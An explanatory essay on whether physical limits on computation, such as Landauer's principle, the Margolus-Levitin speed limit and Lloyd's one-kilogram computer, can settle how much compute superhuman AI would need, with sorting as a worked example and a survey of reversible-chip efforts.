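# Whether physics can tell us how much computing superhuman AI needs

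## What physics can limit and what a compute requirement is

Computers are physical machines, so the laws of physics limit what they can do. A machine with a given amount of energy can take only so many steps per second. A given volume can hold only so much information, and a machine that erases information has to give off heat. Physicists have studied these limits since the mid-twentieth century and can now write the main ones as short formulas with known constants.

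The same formulas turn up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers expect AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a person on most cognitive tasks, and some expect superintelligence, meaning AI far above people on nearly all of them. Both would run on computers, which raises the question of whether physics can tell us how much computing they would need, or whether some level of intelligence would need more than physics allows. A formula for the top speed of a computer can't answer this without a figure for how much computing the intelligence takes, and that figure is much harder to find.

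### Operations, bits and FLOP

A bit is a quantity with two possible values, 0 and 1. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit or combining two bits into one. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 regardless of its previous value, leaving no record of that value in the machine. Many ordinary operations also erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, and a machine that keeps only the output has no record of which pair it was.

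Erasing one random bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit, known as Landauer's principle, in 1961. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Reversible computing is not subject to the limit because it doesn't erase information.

AI researchers count in a larger unit, the floating-point operation or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step on two numbers that the computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. The EU's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers (European Commission, *Article 3*). FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. One FLOP can take hundreds or thousands of operations on single bits, depending on the precision of the numbers, so comparing a physical limit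 in bit flips with an AI budget in FLOP requires a conversion.

Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. The largest known training run, according to the research institute Epoch AI, produced xAI's language model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers also use compute for research and inference, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for all three uses. Any claim about how much compute intelligence "needs" has to specify which of these uses it includes, because a developer can often use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, or the reverse.

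Performance also depends on memory and communication between chips, so two machines with the same FLOP/s can differ in how fast they run the same model. A November 2026 report by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compares inference hardware by memory, communication between chips and FLOP/s.

### Ceiling, budget and requirement

People who argue about physics and AI tend to confuse three amounts of computing. The physical ceiling is the largest number of operations, stored bits or erasures that physics allows for a given energy, mass, volume or temperature. A sufficient budget is an amount of compute that a working system or an argument has shown to be enough for some performance. The compute requirement is the smallest number of operations any program could use to reach a stated performance on stated tasks.

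A working system sets an upper limit on the training compute its abilities require. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so that much is enough for whatever Grok 4 can do. This doesn't set a lower limit, because a better method might produce the same abilities with far less.

Better methods keep reducing the compute budget for a given task. AlexNet, a neural network, set a record for recognizing images in 2012. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the training compute needed to match AlexNet with the best available methods has fallen about threefold per year. At that rate, the budget shrinks almost 60,000-fold in a decade. The task's actual requirement, whatever that is, has stayed the same because the task hasn't changed.

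This fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters often multiply physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date and call the product effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold per year, from hardware that improves 1.5 times, investment that grows 2.5 times and algorithms that improve threefold. A physical ceiling applies to the hardware part of that product. For a fixed task on a fixed kind of machine, the algorithmic part stops growing when a program reaches the compute requirement, which is the fewest operations that can do the task.

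A physical limit on how much computing a machine can do does not by itself determine the minimum a task needs. The limit depends on the machine's energy, mass, volume and temperature, and is the same whether the machine sorts a list, plays chess or designs a drug. At 300 kelvin, for instance, a machine can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 random bits per joule of heat it releases, but we cannot work out from this figure how many erasures it takes to prove a theorem.

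Let C be the ceiling for a machine and R the requirement for a task. The machine cannot do the task if R is greater than C. Showing this requires a lower bound on R that is above C. Showing that the machine can do the task requires a budget below C that is sufficient for the task, in a form the machine could run. Both arguments need a fact about the task, which C does not provide. The human brain provides a useful one because it proves that human intelligence is physically possible, but converting that fact into a number of operations is a separate problem.

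### From a task to a physical cost

A derivation that ends in a physical minimum for some ability has three links:

- a stated task, with a score that settles whether a program has succeeded;
- a proof of the fewest operations that any program needs to reach that score;
- the physical cost of those operations in energy, time or heat.

Physics enters only at the last of these. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) define the physical time cost of solving a "well-defined problem" as the smallest product of energy and time over all the physical processes that solve it, converted into a number of bit flips. They argue that a quantum computer can work at the physical speed limit, so this product is proportional to the problem's ordinary computational complexity, which is the number of logical steps needed to solve it. Physics thus gives the constant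 of proportionality. The number of steps has to come from computer science, and steps can be counted only if the problem is well defined.

### Sorting a billion items

For sorting, all three links exist. The task is to put n different items in order when every starting order is equally likely and the program can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time. The scoring requires the final order to be right every time.

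A program that sorts n items by comparing them must distinguish all n! possible starting orders, where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × ... × 1, because each order needs a different rearrangement. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so a program that makes k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k cases. Therefore 2^k must be at least n!, which means that k must be at least log2(n!). For a billion items, this is about 2.8 × 10^10 comparisons, and no comparison sort, however clever, can use fewer on average.

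Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, never makes more than about 2.9 × 10^10 comparisons on a billion items. That is within two percent of the proven lower bound, and the true requirement lies between the two. The exact requirement can be hard to determine even in this textbook case. For thirteen items, the counting argument gives a lower bound of 33 comparisons, but the true minimum is 34.

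The sort must also release a minimum amount of heat, because it takes a list that could be in any of n! equally likely arrangements and leaves it in one. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: a step that takes A equally likely states to B equally likely states must release at least kT ln(A/B) of heat, whatever the machine's design. For the sort, the minimum is kT ln(n!), which is the same as log2(n!) erased bits at kT ln 2 each. For a billion items at 300 kelvin, this is about 8 × 10^-11 joules. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) states the result as a theorem about any comparison sort that destroys its input.

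Real machines use far more energy than this minimum. Sort Benchmark, a long-running contest for sorting programs, used to have a category for the energy it takes to sort a billion records of 100 bytes each. The winning entry of 2007 used 88,000 joules. By 2013 a laptop did it with 12,092 joules, still about 10^14 times the minimum. Each winning result shows an amount of energy that is enough for the task, and that amount fell sevenfold in six years while the minimum did not change. The 2007 figure was therefore at least seven times the energy required, and the minimum would have been off by a far larger factor as a forecast of what machines would use.

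### How far the sorting result reaches

Every condition in the task statement matters. Without the random starting order, for example, both numbers can be much smaller. If the list is almost in order, a suitable program needs little more than one comparison per item, and there is little disorder to erase.

The restriction to comparisons matters just as much. Radix sort uses the digits of the items instead. It distributes the items into buckets by their last digit, then by the next to last, and so on. With ten-byte keys, as in the benchmark, a radix sort that takes one byte at a time places each of a billion items in a bucket ten times. That makes 10^10 placements and no comparisons. Placements and comparisons are different operations, so this total is not directly comparable to the proven minimum of 2.8 × 10^10 comparisons, but that minimum does not apply to radix sort. The sorting theorem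 therefore gives a requirement only for programs that sort by comparing items. The requirement defined above covers all programs, and the obvious lower bound for those is much weaker, namely that a program has to look at every item at least once.

The heat is avoidable. Demaine and colleagues describe a merge sort that erases nothing. It first tags each item with its original position. An ordinary merge loses the record of which of the two lists each item came from, but the tags preserve it, so the machine can run every step backwards. At the end the machine holds the original list and a sorted copy, and it has used the same time and memory as an ordinary sort, up to a constant factor. The theoretical minimum of heat is zero, even though the program still makes its comparisons.

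However, Condon and colleagues point out that if the machine sorts one list after another and overwrites the old ones, erasing them produces heat. The heat comes from losing the record of the starting order, and a machine of finite size that keeps working will eventually fill its memory and have to erase that record.

Some designs must release more heat than the minimum. Condon and colleagues analyse Batcher's sorting network, a fixed arrangement of gates that each compare two items and swap them if necessary. When n distinct items arrive in random order, the network's heat must grow as n(log n)^2, but losing the starting order accounts only for n log n. The extra heat arises because many of the gates receive their two inputs in either order with similar probability, and each gate acts without any information about the rest of the circuit. Adding a different network in front that first gets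 nearly all inputs into order reduces the total to n log n. The way a program arranges its steps can therefore change how much heat it releases, even if its gates are as efficient as thermodynamics permits.

*The physical limit of logical compare operation* (2014) reverses this derivation for sorting, using heat to find the number of steps, but its inference is invalid. The paper takes the minimum energy of the whole sort, about kTn ln n, assigns at least kT ln 2 to each comparison, and arrives at the correct, familiar minimum number of comparisons. But if kT ln 2 is only a minimum, some comparisons could use more energy, and a few of those could account for the total. The assumed minimum also fails for the reversible merge sort, whose comparisons need not produce any heat.

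The same paper contains what looks like the best counterexample. It argues that radix sort cannot go below the energy minimum either, since writing each of n bucket entries dissipates about kT ln n. If that is correct, radix sort uses about n steps and comparison sort about n log2 n, yet both produce the same heat. Dividing the heat by kT ln 2 gives a number of erased bits, but it doesn't determine the number of operations.

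### The missing links for intelligence

If physics alone cannot determine how many operations sorting takes, it is unlikely to do so for intelligence. The minimum resources an operation uses and the maximum speed at which it can run are well understood, and these limits are the same whatever the program does. The difficulty is in working out how many operations the task needs.

Genewein and colleagues give one of the more concrete descriptions of superintelligence. They mean at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. They say they prefer coarse characterizations to sharp definitions, and this one is good enough for their purpose of discussing where AI might go. But no one could prove a minimum compute requirement for it, because it doesn't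 specify which problems the system must solve or how good its answers must be. In sorting, changing from random to nearly sorted lists cut the count by more than a factor of ten, and the range of problems experts work on allows far more variation than that.

The compute a task needs also depends on the standard of success. Genewein and colleagues note that the known limits from complexity theory are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less compute. They also list physical limits, from the speed of light to Landauer's principle, but concede that it isn't easy to predict from any of these limits whether a superintelligence could have some concrete capability, such as simulating a full human brain. They call the question of how compute will translate into capabilities "hard to answer".

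Reilly and Lloyd make a bolder claim, that the path to AGI lies in new kinds of computing closer to the thermodynamic limits rather than in scaling up current designs. They base this on a comparison between the megawatts used to train large language models and the roughly 20 watts used by a brain. The comparison suggests that computing could use much less energy, but without an estimate of how much computation general intelligence takes, it cannot show that a large, inefficient machine would fall short.

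So for intelligence, the physical resources that computation requires are largely known. The open question is what researchers can supply for the other two links, a task with a score and a proof of the fewest operations needed to reach that score. They have looked for substitutes in the brain, the energy use of chips, thermodynamics, the mathematics of ideal agents, complexity theory and measurements of existing programs.

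## Lloyd's one-kilogram computer and the limits on speed and memory

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a computer weighing one kilogram and filling one litre. He called this imaginary machine the "ultimate laptop". The calculation uses four constants of nature and no facts about chips. The constants are the speed of light, Planck's constant, the gravitational constant and Boltzmann's constant. The machine's energy limits its speed, and its entropy limits its memory.

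### How energy limits speed

A machine that stores a bit needs two physical states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty, which physicists call orthogonal states. Flipping the bit means moving from one state to the other, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that move. Lloyd relies on a theorem about this minimum time that Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998).

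A quantum system is in general a superposition of states with different energies. Let p_n be the probability of finding it at energy E_n, counting the lowest possible energy as zero, and let E be the average. The parts of the superposition oscillate at frequencies proportional to their energies, so they drift out of step. After a time t, the overlap between the system's current state and its starting state is

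A(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ),

where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. When the overlap reaches 0, the system is in a distinguishable state. Now for any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = E_n t/ħ and averaging over the energies gives

Re A ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im A.

If A is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1. The minimum time is therefore πħ/2E. An equal superposition of states with energies 0 and 2E takes exactly this long, so nobody can improve the bound.

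Physicists already had a similar formula that used the spread in energy instead of the average. A system with a modest average energy can have an arbitrarily large spread, so that formula didn't set a speed limit based on average energy. The new theorem did. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, later combined the two bounds. They also connect the theorem about quantum states to computers by stating that a move to a distinguishable state "can be taken as the elementary step of a computational process".

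On that interpretation, a system of average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or 6 × 10^33 for each joule. This is the rate for flipping back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin derive half that rate for a long sequence of different states, and Lloyd accepts the lower figure for more complicated operations, but a factor of two hardly matters here. One kilogram has an energy of mc^2, or 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so the ultimate laptop can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

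Splitting the machine into more parts that work in parallel makes each part slower and doesn't raise this total. If N gates share the energy equally, each has E/N and can perform 2E/πħN operations per second, so together they can still perform 2E/πħ operations per second.

### Memory, size and the speed of light

A system that could be in any of W states can store log2 W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, so its maximum memory is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Calculating that maximum exactly for one kilogram in one litre would require a complete theory of matter and gravity, so Lloyd estimates it by supposing that all the mass has turned into light in thermal equilibrium. The light would have an energy of 9.0 × 10^16 joules and a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which comes to 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Other kinds of particle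 would add only a little, because the entropy grows as the fourth root of the number of kinds. Ten thousand times as many kinds would give ten times the memory.

If the machine uses all these bits, each can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the machine's ten centimetres, and in that time a bit can flip roughly ten billion times. The machine therefore works as an enormous number of small, mostly independent parts, and it would reach full speed only on problems that can be divided in the same way. A long calculation in which every step needs the previous result would leave most of the machine idle.

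Compressing the machine shortens the delay but reduces its memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a general limit of this kind in 1981, after studying what happens to entropy when matter falls into a black hole. For a system of energy E within radius R, the Bekenstein bound on entropy is S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere it permits 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 10^11 times more than Lloyd's radiation holds, so it is a loose limit for a machine of that size. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, examined whether this bound on entropy also limits usable information, by analysing messages to an accelerating receiver who has access to only part of space. The capacity for ordinary bits and quantum bits obeys the bound, but the capacity for zero-bits, a weaker resource, does so only if the sender is also restricted to part of space.

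A black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound exactly. One kilogram becomes a black hole at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, where its memory is only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes. The speed limit is still 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second because the energy hasn't changed. A signal can travel around the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip, so the machine no longer has to work in parallel. The hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after about 10^32 operations.

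Lloyd left open whether anyone could program a black hole. In their 2025 paper, Reilly and Lloyd conclude that error correction alone probably makes programming one intractable. The number of operations a black hole performs in its lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but its memory grows only as the square, so it has very little room to record its errors. For a one-kilogram black hole, their formula allows about one error per 10^15 operations.

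### Bremermann's earlier limit

Almost forty years before Lloyd, the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed nearly the same limit. In *Optimization through evolution and recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no system, "artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass.

Bremermann assumed that a machine represents information by energy levels. By his reading of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a measurement lasting Δt cannot distinguish levels closer together than h/Δt. A machine of mass m has total energy mc^2, which divides into mc^2 Δt/h units of that size. At one bit per unit, the limit is mc^2/h bits per second. For a gram this is 1.4 × 10^47, which he rounded up.

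Lloyd reports several criticisms of Bremermann's reasoning. The main one is that Bremermann misread the uncertainty principle, which limits how quickly a system with a given spread in energy can change into a distinguishable state. Lloyd calls it a fallacy to read the principle as setting the time needed to measure an energy to a given accuracy. Critics also objected that Bremermann ignored the possibility of several states having the same energy, and that he neglected nonlinear effects in communication.

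Lloyd's result, 2E/πħ, equals 4E/h, which is four times Bremermann's expression. The agreement is not very surprising. Energy divided by Planck's constant has the units of a rate, so almost any argument that uses only those two quantities will give E/h times some small number.

Bremermann had already applied his limit to machine intelligence. He calculated that a computer as massive as the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits, whereas chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. He concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties of pattern recognition and theorem proving. This is correct for exhaustive search, but chess programs have since surpassed every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

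### What the one-kilogram machine takes for granted

Lloyd acknowledges that his machine is far from anything people could build. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and is not used for computing. To use that energy, the machine would have to convert its matter into radiation, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. He assumes that someone could control every detail of this state, but notes that no one can currently do so.

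Errors would be a problem even with perfect control of the design, because the machine has to export them through its surface. If it sends them out as radiation at the temperature of its memory, a surface of 100 square centimetres can pass about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so the machine can tolerate about one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power of the Sun. Lloyd takes this as a reason to run it more slowly.

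Noise also keeps a machine below the theoretical maximum speed. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system can't reach the limit exactly if its state is so noisy that every possibility has a nonzero probability.

Lloyd also estimates a maximum speed for a one-kilogram computer whose matter is not converted into energy. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit, and electric forces between nuclei and electrons switch the bits, each bit can change about 10^15 times per second. That makes 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the headline figure. This limit is more useful for thinking about real machines, although no one knows how to build a computer that reaches either one.

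### Does energy alone limit speed?

The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how quickly a system can reach a state distinguishable from its current one. Lloyd's limit on computing speed also assumes that every operation takes the machine to such a state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed a counterexample to that assumption.

Jordan's machine has a register for the data and a clock that records how many gates have acted on it. In a conventional design, the clock is at one position at a time, and each tick takes the machine to a new, distinguishable state. Jordan instead starts the clock in a superposition spread over about G positions, where G is the number of gates in the computation. This broad wave packet drifts along the line of positions. When it has moved one position, a gate has acted, but the packet still overlaps almost completely with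 where it was before, so the machine is in nearly the same state. Over the whole computation, the machine passes through about three distinguishable states, regardless of G.

Jordan adds idle steps before and after the computation so that the starting state contains no finished work. The packet begins entirely within the idle steps before the computation and ends mostly within those after it. In one example with five times as many steps as gates, a measurement at the end finds the completed result with a probability of at least 88 percent.

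In the basic version, the running time of a computation with G gates grows as G^2, while its average energy falls as 1/G^2. Their product therefore stays roughly constant as G increases, so the ratio of operations per second to energy has no upper limit. The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds, because it doesn't limit how many gates a computation can perform with a given energy and time.

Jordan's machine also undermines Reilly and Lloyd's claim that the smallest energy-time product for a problem is proportional to its number of logical steps. The machine's energy-time product doesn't grow with the number of steps, so the claim needs a further assumption about what machines can do.

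Jordan doesn't think physics permits unlimited speed. His construction needs many extra quantum bits for the clock, and nobody has shown that it could withstand noise. Making it run ever faster at a fixed energy also requires the forces between its parts to grow without limit. He leaves open whether a cap on those forces would restore a speed limit. A cap on how densely a machine can pack its bits, combined with a maximum signal speed, would restore one, because neighbouring bits can't interact before a signal crosses the gap between them.

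This is easy to estimate for ordinary matter. Light crosses the 2.5 × 10^-10 metres between neighbouring atoms in about 10^-18 seconds, so a kilogram of 10^25 atoms can perform at most around 10^43 operations per second. That ceiling is a thousand times above Lloyd's own figure for ordinary matter, but it doesn't depend on the disputed step. Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is less well supported. Jordan warns that combining the Bekenstein bound with the speed of light may not give a valid limit either, since distance may lose its usual meaning at such densities.

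### The limits that engineers meet

Even if Lloyd's ceiling is correct, it has no influence on the design of computers. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) compared the known limits with actual machines and judged Lloyd's "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". Lloyd calculated that computers would need 250 years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to reach his ceiling. At the time of Markov's review, the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected another 10 to 20 years of Moore's law.

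Some limits that look much tighter turned out to be avoidable. By the usual formula for the sharpness of a lens, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres shouldn't be able to print transistor features of 65 nanometres. The formula was correct, but it assumed that the stencil looks like the image. Manufacturers distorted the stencil so that the blurred image came out right, and used the same light to print features as small as 14 nanometres.

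Markov considers one limit from basic physics reasonably tight. The computer scientist David Fisher derived it in 1988 from the limited speed of signals. Suppose a computation that takes T steps on one processor is spread over a three-dimensional grid of processors, each of which can signal only its neighbours in one step. After t steps, signals from at most about t^3 processors can have reached the one that gives the answer, and each processor has done at most t steps of work. At most about t^4 steps can therefore have contributed to the answer, so t must be at least about the fourth root of T. On a flat chip, t must be at least about the cube root of T. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of 10^24 steps would take at least 10^6 steps in three dimensions and 10^8 in two, however many processors are used.

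Ordinary chips have the same problem. By 2014, wires accounted for most of the volume and delay of an integrated circuit, and a signal could not cross a whole chip in one clock cycle. By then, between 50 and 80 percent of the gates in fast chips only boosted signals on long wires. Power was the other main constraint, since chips could no longer run all their transistors at once without overheating.

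These limits affect what AI developers can build and how fast it runs, but Fisher's bound still needs T, the number of steps in the computation, as an input.

### Counting operations in living things

Reilly and Lloyd define a "bio-op" as the making or breaking of a chemical bond in a living thing, and estimate that one human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 of them per second. They point out that all the world's electronic computers together perform about the same number of logical operations per second.

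Lloyd and Reilly (2025) write in a companion paper, *Natural Intelligence*, that a body uses about 100 watts, that 1 to 10 percent of this goes directly into bio-ops, and that each bio-op takes roughly 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so these inputs give 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 bio-ops per second. To get the published range, all 100 watts would have to go into bio-ops.

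A larger problem with the comparison is that it counts operations differently for the body and for computers. It counts every molecular event in the body as an operation, but only completed logical steps in a computer, even though Reilly and Lloyd say that each of these steps moves millions of electrons. If we counted electrons the way they count molecules, the computers' count would be far higher than the body's. All of these numbers also come from dividing a power by the energy of a chemical bond, not from the physical speed limit.

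The estimate for the brain also depends on what counts as an operation. Lloyd and Reilly put it at about 10^19 operations per second if each neurotransmitter molecule counts as one, between 10^15 and 10^18 if each firing of a neuron or synapse does, and a few times 10^12 if only the information in the neurons' signals counts. They estimate that all life since its origin has performed 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops. Kurian (2025) had already applied the speed limit to the same organisms. His lower bound, based on light emission in protein fibres, is ten orders of magnitude below their estimate, and his upper bound, based on the full mc^2 of living matter, is eight to ten orders above it. All these figures are compatible with the speed limit.

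Lloyd and Reilly compare the 10^50 bio-ops of evolution with the 10^14 to 10^15 bits of text used to train language models, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to match the efficiency and sophistication of natural intelligence. But this compares an amount of processing with an amount of data. Moreover, most of the bio-ops kept cells alive and had no connection with brains.

Reilly and Lloyd also infer an "inescapable trade-off" between speed and energy efficiency in AI from the speed limit. But the energy in the formula is the energy a system contains while it computes, which it need not use up. Lloyd's 2000 paper describes a machine that takes energy from a battery for an operation and returns it afterwards. Today's chips are also far below the limit. A modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation. The formula would allow 6 × 10^17 operations per second with that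 energy, while chips run at a few billion cycles per second.

They also warn that errors will become the main constraint on AI agents that run for a long time. Correcting errors does require more physical resources the longer a computation runs. However, they give no error rate for any AI system, so the amount required remains unknown.

### What the ceiling rules out

A physical limit on computing can rule out a method when we know how many operations the method takes. Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key takes about 10^77 trials. If Lloyd's machine had started at the Big Bang and tested one key per operation, it would have tested about two billionths of them by now. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* reports Lloyd's later estimate that the whole universe has performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. That is roughly one operation for each possible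 game of chess. These limits rule out exhaustive search, but they leave open whether a cleverer method could find the key or win the game.

The only figures we have for minds are estimates of how much computing the brain does, and many of these are around 10^15 FLOP/s. Lloyd's limit is more than 35 orders of magnitude higher. Allowing a thousand elementary operations for each FLOP reduces the gap to 32 orders of magnitude, and using Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter instead of a ball of radiation reduces it further to 22. The limit for one kilogram of ordinary matter would still be ten orders of magnitude above the needs of a superintelligence that required a trillion times as much computing as a brain.

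We already know from the brain that about 1.4 kilograms of matter is enough for human intelligence. We could learn more from the ceiling only if it were low enough to rule out some of the brain estimates. Even if an estimate were a billion times too low, the corrected figure would still be below the ceiling.

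## The heat cost of erasing information and how far chips are from it

Lloyd's speed limit is so far above any real machine that engineers can ignore it. The limit on heat is much closer. A computer must release at least a certain amount of heat for every random bit it erases, and by one common estimate the best AI chips are within a factor of a few million of that minimum.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

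Landauer's principle follows from the entropy of a single bit. If a system has probability p_i of being in state i, its entropy is

S = −k Σ p_i ln p_i.

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit sets it to 0, which reduces its entropy to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the bit and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin.

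The derivation applies whatever the bit is made of, but the minimum heat depends on how likely each value is. If the bit is 1 only one time in a hundred, its entropy is 8 percent of k ln 2, and the minimum heat falls in proportion. If the machine can compute the bit's value from other data it holds, resetting the bit has no minimum heat.

A team at the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon tested the principle in 2012 with a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. A laser created two neighbouring traps, one representing 0 and the other 1. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again, so the bead ended in the same trap wherever it had started. The average heat approached kT ln 2 as the team stretched the procedure to tens of seconds. Single runs sometimes released less, because water molecules jostle the bead at random,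 but the limit applies to the average. In 2016 another group obtained results consistent with the limit in nanoscale magnetic memory bits.

Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit. It works at −269°C, where the limit, kT ln 2, is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, so the bit uses less than a tenth of the room-temperature limit. However, a refrigerator has to remove the heat, and even a perfect one would release about 72 joules into the room for each joule it removed. This brings the total back to five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators do worse, which greatly reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

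### Computing without erasing

Ordinary arithmetic discards its inputs, as an AND gate does. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer considered a computer that would record every step instead, but gave up on the idea because the records would soon fill the memory.

His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this in 1973. It needs gates that lose nothing. A reversible version of the AND gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves two of them alone and flips the third if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again resets it to 0. A machine built from such gates can proceed as follows:

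1. It runs the computation forward, writing intermediate results into blank memory.
2. It copies the answer into a separate blank area.
3. It runs the computation backward, which returns the intermediate results to blank.

The machine then holds only the input and the answer, and it has erased nothing. The procedure takes about twice as long as the ordinary computation and needs memory for every intermediate result until the reversal is complete.

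In 1989 Bennett showed how a reversible computer can save memory by running longer. The machine divides the computation into segments and stores its state only at certain checkpoints. To cover two segments, it computes the first checkpoint, continues to the second, and then runs the first segment backward to clear the first checkpoint, which makes three segment runs instead of two. Applying the same method at every scale, it can cover 1,024 segments with 59,049 segment runs while never storing more than 11 checkpoints beyond the starting state. This takes about 58 times the work of running each segment once, but about a hundredth of the storage needed to keep a checkpoint for every segment. Other versions trade time for memory at different rates.

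Some computations avoid these costs. Michael Frank, a physicist and engineer who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, gave the example of simulating a reversible physical system. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), he said that for other computations, designers would have to find the point where the energy savings outweigh the overhead, and that researchers had done very little work on this.

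Reversible logic alone saves little, because ordinary chips also waste energy by switching abruptly. Charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V in one jump turns ½CV^2 into heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about CV^2 × RC/t, where R is the resistance, so a rise that takes ten times as long wastes a tenth as much.

This gives reversible chips a trade-off between energy and speed, which Hannah Earley worked out in detail in 2022. According to *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025), a reversible chip running at half the clock speed uses a quarter of the power, so two such chips do the original work on half the power. By the same rule, a hundredfold saving takes a hundred times as many chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed. AI suits this fairly well because much of its arithmetic can run in parallel, but the extra chips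 cost money. Frank said in 2020 that he knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve the trade-off, though there might be one.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

The company furthest along is probably Vaire Computing, a London start-up that Earley co-founded and where Frank now works. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that its new components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. But its first complete test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ice River combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply in which energy moves back and forth, so the chip can reuse part of it.

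Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on this power supply and kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers, which move bits along a line. The team made the chip with a 22-nanometre process, much less advanced than those used for AI chips. Its second chip is supposed to be competitive in power, performance and area.

A saving of 30 percent is less than a sixth of an order of magnitude. An ordinary transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, or 35,000 times kT ln 2, so reversible chips would have to become far more efficient before Landauer's limit mattered to them. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. The engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Vaire promises "production silicon this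 decade" in its profile for the AI Infra Summit, but in late 2026 its website listed a team, investors and press coverage, and no product.

### From erasures per joule to FLOP per joule

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill used Landauer's limit to estimate how much AI hardware could improve. They take the limit to be about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An arithmetic step on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing a little more for intermediate results, they assume 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that chips of the time managed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below that ceiling.

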